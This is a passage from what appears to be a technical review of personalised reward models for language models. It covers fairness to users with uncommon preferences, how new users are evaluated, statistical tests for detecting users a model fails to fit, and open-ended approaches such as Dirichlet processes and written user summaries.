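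Methods may often trade fairness to minority users against the ability to adapt to new users. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods and concluded that VPL adapts to new users but does not treat minority users fairly. Two other approaches were fair to minority users but could not adapt to new ones: training a separate reward model for each person, and learning an embedding for each user identifier, as PAFO does.

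### A gap close to zero

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more even result with real people. Its reward model is a language model that reads a few of a user's past choices and describes what the user seems to want from the current conversation. It turns this description into weighted criteria, such as helpfulness or openness to several views, and scores each response against them.

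P-GenRM also has 50 *user prototypes*. The researchers converted the written descriptions into embeddings, grouped similar ones with a standard clustering method, and adjusted the group centres to predict choices better. When the system scores a response, it can combine several assessments based on the user's own history with others based on similar users from the same prototype.

On PRISM, accuracy was 66.66 per cent with 16 assessments from the user's own history. Adding data from 8 similar users raised it to 68.06 per cent, but adding data from 16 lowered it to 64.61 per cent. Data from 8 similar users without the user's own history gave only 57.65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take the drop with 16 similar users as a sign that preferences are highly individual.

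To check whether small groups did worse, they calculated P-GenRM's accuracy for each prototype on PRISM, without this borrowing. Each prototype had between 18 and 930 samples. The average accuracy was 0.6532 across all samples and 0.6521 when each prototype counted equally, a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point.

This difference measures something quite specific:

sample average − prototype average = covariance of size and accuracy / average size

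It is close to zero whenever large prototypes are no more accurate than small ones on the whole, even if individual prototypes differ widely. Here accuracy ranged from 58 to 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If every prototype had the median of 105 samples, random variation alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, so there are no clear differences in accuracy between the prototypes.

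### Whether the two studies measure the same thing

Treating Zhao and colleagues' minority and majority on Personal-LLM as two prototypes gives VPL a sample average of 81.25 and a group average of 68.52, a difference of nearly 13 points. PAFO's difference is between 5 and 6 points. P-GenRM looks far fairer than either by this measure, but its groups are of a different kind.

People in a small prototype share an uncommon description, but their choices may still be common. For example, the few people who ask legal questions and want answers that cite the relevant statute would form a small group, yet most other people might also choose the answer with the citation. A large prototype can also include people with uncommon preferences. If people who want short answers and people who want detailed ones are both described as valuing "clear, helpful answers", they may end up in the same prototype,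 and its average error could hide poor predictions for the smaller group.

*Prompts to Proxies* (2025), which uses language models to imitate survey respondents, gives a similar warning about clustering. Text embeddings tend to group descriptions by wording or style, so clusters "do not necessarily" match differences in preference, and averaging can hide uncommon preferences. P-GenRM reduces this risk by adjusting its prototypes to predict choices, but its training also keeps each prototype near the centre of its cluster.

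The prototypes also group samples rather than people. P-GenRM writes a new description for each conversation, so one person can belong to several prototypes. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants specific song titles when asking about music, but several points of view when asking whether people are responsible for immoral actions. A prototype with few samples might therefore represent an unusual topic.

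The measure does detect some inequality, however. A single reward model with 70 billion parameters predicted 63.44 per cent of PRISM choices overall but averaged 60.64 per cent across prototypes, a difference of 2.8 points. This suggests that a model that ignored individual differences was somewhat less accurate for people in smaller groups, and that P-GenRM largely removed this disadvantage. The comparison doesn't show how accurate P-GenRM would be for people who consistently choose what most others reject. There is some evidence that models serve real people of this kind poorly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites two earlier studies for the claim that models systematically mispredict minority annotators even when they predict the majority well.

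### Giving more weight to hard-to-fit users

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, which gives more weight in training to anyone whose choices it predicts badly, without having to decide who belongs to a minority. Like LoRe and PReF, it represents each person as a weighted sum of shared reward components, in this case only two.

Training imitates the arrival of a new user. The system starts from a common set of weights, adjusts them using a tenth of one person's training choices, and measures its loss L on the remaining nine tenths. It then changes the common starting point and the components so that the same adjustment would work better next time. Each person's loss counts in proportion to

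1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ))

where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of users from the easier half, and γ is 0.5. A person exactly at the threshold has a weight of 0.5. Someone whose loss is 0.5 higher has a weight of 0.73, and someone whose loss is 0.5 lower has a weight of 0.27.

The extra weight made little difference. For new users in PRISM, it raised overall accuracy from 64.5 to 64.9 per cent and accuracy for the worst-served tenth from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent. Removing the learned starting point had a larger effect, lowering accuracy for the worst-served tenth to 36.1 per cent. Concentrating training on the hardest tenth of users, instead of the hardest half, did not help that tenth and reduced overall accuracy.

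An accuracy of 38 per cent for the worst tenth may also be less alarming than it looks, because choosing the worst-served people after seeing their results exaggerates inequality. Suppose the model had a true accuracy of 65 per cent for everybody, and each person had ten test pairs. The unluckiest tenth would still average 37 per cent by chance. Zhao and colleagues define the minority by its preferences and not by the model's errors, so their minority figures don't have this problem.

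A high loss can have causes other than rare preferences, such as careless answers. Rare preferences may be easy to predict after a few answers if they are consistent. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their hard-to-learn users include people with "unique or inconsistent feedback". Giving inconsistent people more weight may teach the model to fit noise.

### Accuracy on personal requirements

The studies of real people above report accuracies between about 65 and 76 per cent, but these figures combine general judgements of quality with individual taste. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different person, from a dataset built from question-and-answer websites. Each question came with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one answer that covered the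 listed points and another that avoided them.

The people and their questions are real, but the answers are artificial, and the list of requirements determines which answer counts as preferred. Human annotators confirmed that the two answers differed mainly in how well they met the person's requirements. On a scale of 1 to 5, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on this measure and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored slightly lower for general quality. For questions about society and culture, for example, their helpfulness averaged 4.30, compared with 4.97 for the preferred answers.

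Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in the main comparison, with 75.94 per cent accuracy on questions about lifestyle and personal development, despite having no information about the person asking. Ma and colleagues explain that personal requirements often overlap with what most people would want, so a model can do fairly well by judging general quality. When they gave Gemini the list of requirements, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent across the three subject areas, so most of its errors without the list came from not knowing what the person wanted.

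Methods designed for personalisation did worse than Gemini. Using Llama 3.1 8B without the person's history, VPL scored between 58 and 67 per cent, GPO between 59 and 68, and PAL between 49 and 51. Adding each person's history raised VPL's best score to 70.52 per cent and PAL's to 57.26. The benchmark has only one question from each person, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt these methods, and the scores may understate how well the methods perform with several labelled choices. The newest models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025 and early 2026, and more recent ones may score higher.

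Ma and colleagues break their results down by subject but not by how unusual a person's requirements are, so the 76 per cent could hide a gap like the one Zhao and colleagues found. A model with no information about a person can succeed only where their requirements match general expectations, so people with unusual requirements probably account for more than their share of the errors.

### New people and new kinds of people

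Several of these studies report results for "unseen users", people whose choices were not in the training data. Good results for unseen users do not show that a system can cope with users outside its model, because an unseen user may want exactly what many training users wanted. A user outside the model could even be in the training data.

This distinction matters because of how the data are usually divided. Cai and colleagues randomly assigned half of PRISM's 1,287 users to training and half to testing, and repeated this 20 times. Suppose 13 of those users, or 1 per cent, shared an unusual preference. The chance that all 13 would fall in the test half is less than 1 in 8,000, so the model would almost always train on some of them. A user with a unique preference would be in the test half about half the time, but would hardly affect an average over more than 600 people.

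In these tests, accuracy was almost the same for seen and unseen users. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling scored 65.3 per cent for seen users and 65.2 for unseen ones, and a single reward model scored 64.3 and 64.2. The small gap could mean that Meta Reward Modeling adapts very well to unseen users, but a method that learns little about any user could also produce one. Cai and colleagues suggest the second explanation for a similar pattern among earlier methods, most of which barely improved on the single model.

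Bose and colleagues describe the people in LoRe's tests as "completely new users with unseen preferences", but define them only as people whose data was not used in training. The method in *CoPL* (2025) depends on new users resembling known ones. It represents a new user by averaging the embeddings of known users whose predicted preferences match the new user's answers. If no known user matches well, the method still averages the embeddings of people with other tastes.

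The table shows who was new in the main tests.

| Study | Users | Who was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated | Nobody; the same users made new choices |
| Cai and colleagues | Real | A random half of the people |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated and real | People left out of training, with splits that varied between runs |
| Ma and colleagues | Real questions and requirements, AI-written answers | Everyone; the personalised models had trained on Chatbot Arena users |
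| Kalra and colleagues | Simulated tasks | Users with goals outside the training population |

Testing on a different population, as Ma and colleagues did, may include new kinds of people, but it doesn't identify them. P-GenRM's test on new data has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, then used it to rank six language models by their answers to questions from another site. Its rankings matched the reference ranking more closely than larger models' rankings did. But the reference scores came from other language models, and the test compared overall rankings rather than predictions for individual people.

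A stricter test would leave out every user of one type. On DSP, a researcher could train on four types and then count how many answers the model needed from a literature user. Datasets with few examples of rare preferences make this harder, and CAPE removed criteria held by fewer than three users. Dong and colleagues' version of Personal-LLM would suit this test because each of its eight users follows a different reward model, so leaving out one user removes a whole type.

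*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) tests users whose goals lie outside the training population, but in simulated control tasks rather than conversation. In one task, a car can be rewarded for driving fast, staying in the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions. In another, the reward has four parts, each for reaching a different place. A researcher could train on people who want to reach three of the places, then introduce someone who wants to reach the fourth.

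Their method, P3L, converts each recorded behaviour into an embedding and finds the main directions in which paired behaviours differ. It keeps both ends of every direction, such as faster and slower, and gives more weight to the ones that best predict a new user's answers. These directions depend largely on how the recorded behaviours vary, and much less on which ones the training users preferred. P3L can therefore represent a goal that no training user had, if some recorded behaviours came closer to it than others. Kalra and colleagues report that P3L adapted to users with such goals and predicted preferences more accurately than VPL.

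This is the most direct evidence here that a system can learn the preferences of a kind of person it has no earlier data on. But the new goals still concerned things that the system recorded. The model could not represent a passenger's preference for the scenic route, because the recorded journeys contain no information about the view.

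## Can a system tell that its model does not fit the user?

After the user with the recipes and medicines chose the short answer 12 times in 20, the chat assistant was 99.6 per cent sure that this user was type A, who picks the short answer 80 per cent of the time. That figure shows only that type A predicts the user's choices much better than type B does. To learn whether type A predicts them well, the assistant must compare type A's predictions with the actual choices.

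*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system can become certain of one goal even when none of the goals in its model fits the user. The researchers simulated a robot arm that helps a person steer it towards a goal. The robot's model included two possible goals, and the researchers moved the arm along the best path to a third. Both known goals explained the movement poorly, but one was a slightly better fit, so the robot's belief in that goal quickly rose to 1. If the robot had taken more control as its belief grew, the person would have been left with no control over the arm.

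Measures of uncertainty in personalised reward models have the same limitation. *T-POP* (2025), a method that personalises responses during use, measures uncertainty about "the user's preference parameters", which assumes that some setting of the parameters is right. In VRF, the method of Lee and colleagues, uncertainty depends heavily on how many choices a user has made. A user with three consistent choices had an uncertainty of 0.75, while a user whose ten choices were spread over five preference styles had an uncertainty of 0.56.

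Lee and colleagues also tested calibration, meaning whether predictions made with, say, 80 per cent confidence come true 80 per cent of the time. On PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for a single reward model and 2.7 for VRF. But good calibration across a population can hide a bad fit for some users. If 95 users in 100 pick the short answer 81 per cent of the time and the other five pick it 60 per cent of the time, a prediction of 80 per cent for everyone is almost perfectly calibrated.

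### Comparing the favoured type with the answers

A *fit test* calculates the probability, called a p-value, that a user of a given type would produce a record at least as unusual as the one observed. A type A user would pick the short answer 12 times or fewer in 20 questions 3.2 per cent of the time, so a designer who rejects any type with a p-value below 5 per cent would reject type A.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checks of this kind are essential to Bayesian analysis, because the posterior probabilities of a set of models don't show what is wrong with all of them. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing it with the real data. Their first model of American voters let overall support for Republicans vary by state but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs for each state showed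 that this model did not fit, because the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

The chat assistant's designers could sort the answers by topic in the same way. Suppose the user made the short choice on 11 of the 13 questions about recipes but on only 1 of the 7 about medicines. A type A user would make so few short choices about medicines less than 0.04 per cent of the time, so sorting the same 20 answers by topic gives much stronger evidence against type A. However, this works only if the designers think of sorting by topic. If they try many groupings that have nothing to do with length, about one in 20 will give a p-value below 5 per cent by chance.

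Rejecting a type also doesn't prove that it is useless. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data would reject any of them. After 3,000 answers, the test would usually reject type A for a user who picks short answers 78 per cent of the time, even though treating this user as type A would do almost no harm.

### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

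A designer can also add a hypothesis to the Bayesian calculation for users who are neither type A nor type B. The simplest version treats every rate of short choices from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Suppose this *catch-all* starts with a probability of 1 per cent and the two types share the rest equally. The table shows what happens if the user picks the short answer 60 per cent of the time.

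| Answers | Short choices | Chance of so few from type A | Probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 26% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 12% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 12 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 24 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 60 | 36 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.0004% | 99% |

The catch-all gains slowly because it spreads its probability over every possible result. With 20 questions, it gives each total from 0 to 20 short choices the same probability, 4.8 per cent (1 in 21). Type A gives a total of 12 a probability of 2.2 per cent. The catch-all therefore predicts that result only about twice as well, which is not enough to overcome its low prior. With 100 questions, the catch-all gives a total of 60 a probability of 1 per cent, while type A gives it about 2 in a million.

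With a higher prior, the catch-all would become probable sooner. If its prior were 10 per cent, its probability would reach 32 per cent after 20 answers. But the designer would have to believe that one user in ten fits neither type, or accept that the assistant will take longer to become confident in its types when they are right.

The fit test and the catch-all seem to disagree after 20 answers because the test's figure of 3.2 per cent is the chance of such a record from a type A user, and does not measure how common other kinds of user are. Suppose 1 user in 100 is like the one with the recipes and medicines. If 10,000 people each answered 20 questions, the test would reject the favoured type for about 56 of the 100 users of this kind. It would also reject it for about 320 of the 9,900 people who are type A or type B, so roughly six in seven rejections would be false alarms.

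### How many answers detection needs

With five answers, the fit test can never reject the model. The most even split possible is three to two, and a real type A user makes three or fewer short choices 26 per cent of the time. With ten answers, the test rejects the model only if there is an exact tie, which the user with the recipes and medicines produces 20 per cent of the time. Even with 20 answers, the test fails to detect the misfit for this user 44 per cent of the time.

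Personalised systems often have little data on each user. CAPE asks five questions, and Shenfeld and colleagues present PReF's ability to infer a user's reward from ten answers as an advantage. Lee and colleagues report that people in PRISM had an average of 5.7 conversations. Much longer records exist, but for few people. When Cai and colleagues kept only the people in the Reddit TL;DR dataset with at least 50 labelled pairs, 40 remained, with about 3,750 pairs each. An assistant may therefore finish personalising its answers long before it has enough data to detect that its model doesn't fit the user.

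Developers can detect the problem sooner by combining many users' records. If everyone were type A or type B, the fit test would flag about 32 of every 1,000 users after 20 answers each. If a tenth of users were like the one with the recipes and medicines, it would flag about 85. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the developers would know that the list of types was incomplete, but not which of the 85 users it failed to describe.

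### Robots corrected by hand

The most detailed experiments on detecting a bad fit come from robotics. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues studied a robot arm that learns when people push it, including when they push it for a reason it doesn't represent. Their method rests on a parameter β in the response model:

P(action | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action under θ)

Here θ is the robot's hypothesis about what the person wants. The person acts at random if β is zero and nearly always takes the best action for θ if β is very large. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behaviour and, in their 2020 paper, call it *situational confidence*. If β is low for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

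The same idea applies to the chat assistant. If we multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model by β, type A's rate stays at 80 per cent when β is 1. To match a rate of 60 per cent, β must fall to 0.29.

This only works if the overall size of the scores is fixed. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β gives the same predictions, so Bobu and colleagues restrict θ to a fixed length. A reward model with unrestricted weights would learn small weights for this user, which look the same as mild preferences.

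For physical corrections, the robot estimates β from the excess effort in the person's push. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then subtracts that push's squared force from the squared force of the actual push. Suppose the robot represents only height, and someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. The squared force is 25, but a straight push down would have needed only 9, so the excess is 16. If the sideways force were 1 unit, the excess would be 1 and the estimate of β would be 16 times higher. A large sideways push suggests that the person was not mainly trying to lower the arm.

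The robot then adjusts its learning:

new weights = old weights − α × q × (change in features)

The constant α sets the normal learning rate, and q is the probability that the robot's features explain the correction. A conventional robot always sets q to 1. If q is close to zero, the robot hardly changes its weights.

To calibrate q, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of a cup it was holding. They then calculated β both as if the robot represented the feature being corrected and as if it did not. β was significantly higher when the robot represented the feature, but the two ranges overlapped.

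In the main user study, 12 participants taught the robot to carry a cup lower or hold it upright. For each lesson, the robot represented the relevant feature in some trials but not in others. When the feature was missing, estimating β could not teach the robot the intended lesson, but the robot that estimated β still ended up significantly closer to the intended movement than the conventional robot, and its weights wandered less. When the robot did represent the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

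The study was a favourable test because the calibration data included corrections to the same features. The researchers also told participants what to teach, and so knew which corrections the robot could explain. A chat assistant's designers would rarely have data labelled this way.

### Bad fit or careless user

The 2020 paper adds experiments in which 12 people guided the arm through the whole movement of carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot represented the efficiency of the movement and its distances from the table and a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot didn't represent, confidence was low for every hypothesis.

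The method failed when the starting position changed. Some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took a more direct path past the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. When the robot considered all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence stayed fairly low. Varied demonstrations can therefore help a system detect that a match in one of them is a coincidence.

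The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot represented this feature but expected people to lower the cup immediately. Most lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt to keep the cup low. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right hypothesis.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a preference outside the model for slight noise, and that it cannot distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people behave. Zurek and colleagues also warn that their robot could mistake a very erratic operator with a familiar goal for one with a new goal.

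### Testing a hypothesis that changes its predictions

Counting how often a user picks the short answer is a suitable test if a type makes the same prediction every time. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a test for hypotheses whose predictions change with the history of an interaction. For example, a hypothesis might predict that a user who has just complained about a short answer will pick a detailed one next.

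The test has four steps:

1. At each point in the interaction, draw an action at random from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives. This produces an artificial record of the same length as the real one.
2. Score both records by how well they match the hypothesis, and take the difference.
3. Generate more artificial records, and calculate the same difference for each of them.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the real record's difference would be very unusual among the artificial ones.

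Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried this on simulated agents that chose actions from randomly generated probabilities. With 50 artificial records and a threshold of 1 per cent, the test was often almost 100 per cent accurate over 10,000 steps. But a score based only on how often each action occurred overall was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because over time all the random agents used every action about equally often. Counting short choices without regard to topic has the same weakness.

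The test was less reliable with agents that responded to each other. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the testing agent's own actions had never triggered the behaviour that the hypothesis got wrong. Detection improved when the testing agent acted at random, which let it explore more of the other agent's behaviour. This is a reason for a chat assistant to ask some questions that seem uninformative given its current beliefs.

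Albrecht and colleagues include the test in their theory of hypothesised types as a way to check the types during an interaction. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds, even with 100 artificial records. But the test's high accuracy is an average over 10,000 steps, which is weak evidence of what it could detect in a conversation with 20 steps.

### Personalised language models

There seems to be little or no published work, even from 2025 and 2026, on detecting users who don't fit a personalised language model's assumptions about its users. Researchers do have methods for detecting unusual *responses*. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains several reward models on different parts of the data and measures how much their scores for a response vary. Widely varying scores suggest that the response is unlike anything in the training data. This measure doesn't depend on the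 user, so its value is the same whether or not the response suits them.

A developer could train several personalised reward models and check whether their predictions for a particular user differ. But models with the same gap may all make the same mistake. If each had components for detail and formality but none for humour, they could all represent the user who always picks the joke as someone who dislikes formality.

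The closest existing measure of fit is VISTA's coherence score, which the system doesn't yet use to adjust its responses. The score measures whether a user's answers are unusual, so an atypical user could score low even though the model can represent them.

### What to do about a suspected bad fit

One response is to ask the user an open question. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person should stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low for every hypothesis. If the chat assistant asked the user to choose again between a short and a detailed answer, it would only get more of the same kind of data. An open question, such as "How long should my answers be, and does it depend on the subject?", lets the user describe a preference that is not on the list. A language model can follow the user's answer directly, even if its user types cannot represent it.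 Open questions also work well when the detector is unreliable, because after a false alarm a user who fits the model only has to answer one extra question.

The assistant could instead stop personalising and give a general response. This usually makes responses only slightly worse. In the CAPE experiments, responses designed for the average user scored only about 5 points lower than personalised ones. But a general response still favours what most people want. For the rare types in Zhao and colleagues' DSP data, a single reward model predicted choices worse than chance, so a general response could harm the users whom the detector had correctly identified.

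Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mention another default, the *maximin* strategy, which picks the action whose worst case is least bad. In the earlier example where answers that were too short did more harm, it picks the detailed answer, which was right for the user with the recipes and medicines.

The assistant can also keep its types but learn less from each choice. With β at 0.29 for both types, a short choice multiplies the odds on type A by 1.5 instead of 4. Twelve short choices and eight detailed ones then give odds of 5 to 1, or 84 per cent, where the original model gave 256 to 1. In the earlier example, sending a short answer without asking is now worth 0.67 and asking first is worth 0.74, so the assistant asks. The disadvantage is that the assistant would also take longer to learn what a real type A user wants if that user happened to make a few careless choices.

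## Can the set of possible users be left open?

With a catch-all hypothesis, the assistant can recognize that neither type A nor type B fits a user, but it doesn't add a new type to the list, so it has to start again with the next person who has the same tastes. A system can avoid a fixed list by adding new types as people arrive, or by describing each user in words instead of assigning a type.

### Letting the number of types grow

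The usual tool for adding types is the *Dirichlet process*, a prior over ways of grouping people that sets no limit on the number of groups. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain it as a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to a constant α, the *concentration*. If the customers are users and the tables are types, then after n users

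P(next user joins type k) = (number of users in type k) / (n + α)

P(next user starts a new type) = α / (n + α)

With a concentration of 1 and 99 earlier users, the prior probability that the next user starts a new type is 1 in 100. The user's answers raise or lower this probability by Bayes' rule. A new type's preferences are drawn from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of every type that could exist.

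Suppose 50 of the 99 earlier users are type A and 49 are type B, and the base distribution treats every rate of short choices as equally likely. If the user with the recipes and medicines then makes 12 short choices out of 20, the probability that they belong to a new type is 4 per cent, the same as for the catch-all with a prior of 1 per cent. Leaving the set open helps with later users, because a new type stays on the list. Once ten such people have joined the new type and its rate of short choices has settled at 60 per cent, the next person who makes the same 20 choices has a 61 per cent probability of belonging to it.

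The process becomes less likely to add a type as the number of users grows. With a concentration of 1, the expected number of types is about five among 100 users and ten among 10,000. After 9,999 users split evenly between A and B, the prior probability that the next user belongs to a new type is only 1 in 10,000. If that user made 60 short choices in 100, that probability would rise to 46 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if there had been only 99 earlier users. This is reasonable, since any common type would probably have appeared among the first 9,999 users, but it slows learning about someone whose tastes really are unique.

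### Putting a prior on the number of types

A *mixture of finite mixtures* instead assumes the number of types is finite but unknown, and gives each possible number a prior probability. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) shows that this model also has a seating rule, but a different prior on group sizes. The Dirichlet process tends to produce a few large groups and many very small ones, while a mixture of finite mixtures tends to produce groups of roughly similar size.

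This difference matters a great deal for rare users. Suppose the prior mean is two types (one plus a Poisson number with mean 1) and all possible divisions of the population among the types are equally likely. If the first 99 users fall into two types, the model gives a 97 per cent probability that only two exist. Under Miller and Harrison's formula, the next user then has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of starting a third, compared with 1 in 100 under the Dirichlet process.

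The Dirichlet process has the opposite fault of finding too many groups. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from three groups, it tended to add tiny groups that did not exist, whereas the mixture of finite mixtures settled on three. The two models described the overall distribution of the data about equally well, so the extra groups need not harm predictions.

Even a mixture of finite mixtures finds the right number of types only if its response model is correct. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the response model is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of types falls to zero as data accumulate. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes such misspecification as "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice". A wrong response model leads to certainty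 about one type when the list of types is fixed, but it can lead to more and more types when the list is open, each making up for an error in the model's predictions of how people answer.

### Tests on rankings and films

Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, applied the Dirichlet process to rankings. Each type in their model has a central ranking, and a person's ranking is more probable the closer it is to that central ranking. They simulated groups of 100 people who belonged to three types and gave incomplete information about their preferences among 30 items. Using the Dirichlet process, they found three types in 93 per cent of datasets when people listed their favourites, and in 87 per cent when people compared pairs. With the older method, in which researchers fit several fixed numbers of types and choose one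 from a plot, they found three types in 57 and 33 per cent of datasets respectively.

These simulations did not test rare users, because the smallest type made up a quarter of the population. The researchers also set the concentration to 0.025, so the prior chance that the hundredth person starts a new type is about 1 in 4,000.

On real film ratings from 206 people, the process settled on two types. It gave held-out preferences a median probability of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for a model with two fixed types. The concentration was 0.007, so the model allowed new types but gave the last person a prior chance of only about 1 in 29,000 of starting one.

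Pearce and Erosheva's mixture of finite mixtures placed 16 of 17 grant proposal reviewers in one class and the remaining reviewer in a class alone. A separate class keeps the majority's answers from skewing the estimates of an unusual person's preferences, but it also leaves only that person's answers to estimate from, so the estimates for this reviewer were very uncertain. This reviewer was also one of two whose rankings conflicted strongly with their own ratings, so the separate class may reflect inconsistent answers as well as unusual tastes.

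Using the same model, Pearce and Erosheva found eight classes among 5,000 people surveyed about sushi. The smallest class, with 5 per cent of the population, liked egg, shrimp and cucumber roll best. Five of the other seven had fatty tuna in their top three. The researchers had chosen priors under which the expected number of classes was two for the reviewers and eight for the sushi eaters, the same numbers they found. They warn that such priors can be highly influential.

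### Estimating the whole distribution

A system can also do without a prior on types and look for whatever distribution of preferences best explains the population's choices. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, study this approach for paired choices. If x lists the differences between two responses' features, and β lists one person's weights on those features, the share of people who choose the first response is

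p(x) = average over people of 1 / (1 + exp(−x·β))

The method searches for the distribution of β that makes the recorded choices most probable. A distribution on finitely many points can always achieve the best fit, so the result looks like a list of types, but the data determine the number of types and the β of each. The algorithm starts with many random points, moves them to improve the fit, and then adjusts the weight on each.

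The search still needs a boundary, because the best fit might otherwise require infinitely strong preferences. A wider boundary can include people with more extreme preferences, but it makes the estimate less reliable. With eight features, doubling its radius can raise the main term in Li and colleagues' error bound by a factor of up to 2⁸, or 256, so the same guarantee could require hundreds of times as many choices. Paired choices also give little direct information about how extreme a person's weights are. In simulations, Li and colleagues could choose a suitable radius by testing predictions on held-out data.

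Their general guarantees cover the share of people who choose each response, not the distribution of β. Different populations can produce the same shares, so an accurate estimate of the shares may still give a poor prior for a new user.

### What stays closed

All these methods fix the features and the response model in advance. The Dirichlet process and the mixture of finite mixtures also fix a base distribution, while the method of Li and colleagues fixes a search radius. In the chat example, each new type has a single rate of choosing short answers, so the Dirichlet process can learn that a group picks them 60 per cent of the time, but not that the group wants them only for recipes.

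Changing the base distribution makes more difference than leaving the number of types open. Suppose each new type instead has separate rates for recipes and medicines, with every pair of rates equally likely. The 20 answers are sorted by topic, with short choices in 11 of the 13 about recipes and 1 of the 7 about medicines. With the same prior of 1 in 100, the probability of a new type is then 65 per cent instead of 4. But the designers had to know that topic mattered to choose this base distribution.

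### Describing users in words

A written description seems to avoid this problem, because it can express a preference such as "short answers about recipes, detailed ones about medicines" without a special feature for it. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) builds a personalised reward model around such descriptions. Its method, PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), uses one language model to write a summary of the user and another to score responses using that summary.

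The two models are trained alternately. The summariser reads some of a user's past choices and writes a summary, which the reward model uses to predict another choice by the same user. The summariser's reward is the log probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice. The reward model then trains on the new summaries. A summary therefore counts as good only if it helps predict choices, however accurate it sounds.

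Training changed what the summaries contained. On the Pets data, an untrained summariser said one user preferred "short, factual information", which had nothing to do with the user's choices. The trained summariser correctly identified an interest in cats.

The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly with a reward model of half a billion parameters. In the last column, all the training users preferred cats or dogs, and the test users preferred birds or rabbits.

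| Method | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types | Pets, new animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.1 | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
| Past choices placed in the prompt | 59.6 | 57.3 | 72.5 |
| Untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.4 | 85.8 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 61.8 | 93.7 |
| True preferences given in words | 69.0 | 71.4 | 100 |

The result for new animals is important because, unlike most tests on unseen users, it covers a kind of preference that was absent from training. VPL's learned vector separated cat lovers from dog lovers but was useless for birds and rabbits. Text summaries generalised much better, and most of their benefit did not require training the summariser.

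The gain was smaller on PRISM, where PLUS learned from five of a person's conversations and predicted choices in the sixth with 62.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.8 for a single reward model and 60.4 for VPL. Nam and colleagues also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, which wrote responses for 308 people who were not in the training data. These responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 72 per cent of the time. The judge was a reward model with access to the preferences people had stated in a survey, so the result does not show that the people themselves would have agreed.

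### Testing guesses about a person

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues developed, writes a *persona*, a short description of the user, without training a summariser for the purpose. It has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which of two responses the user preferred and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to wrong guesses, repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
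2. The model writes a persona from these explanations.
3. The system chooses some of the user's past choices to show alongside the persona, again by testing which ones help to predict the rest.

These tests are weak for people who have made few choices, including many of the Chatbot Arena users. Suppose the system keeps three pairs for checking. A set of explanations unrelated to the user's preferences would predict all three correctly by chance one time in eight. With ten such sets, at least one would do so 74 per cent of the time.

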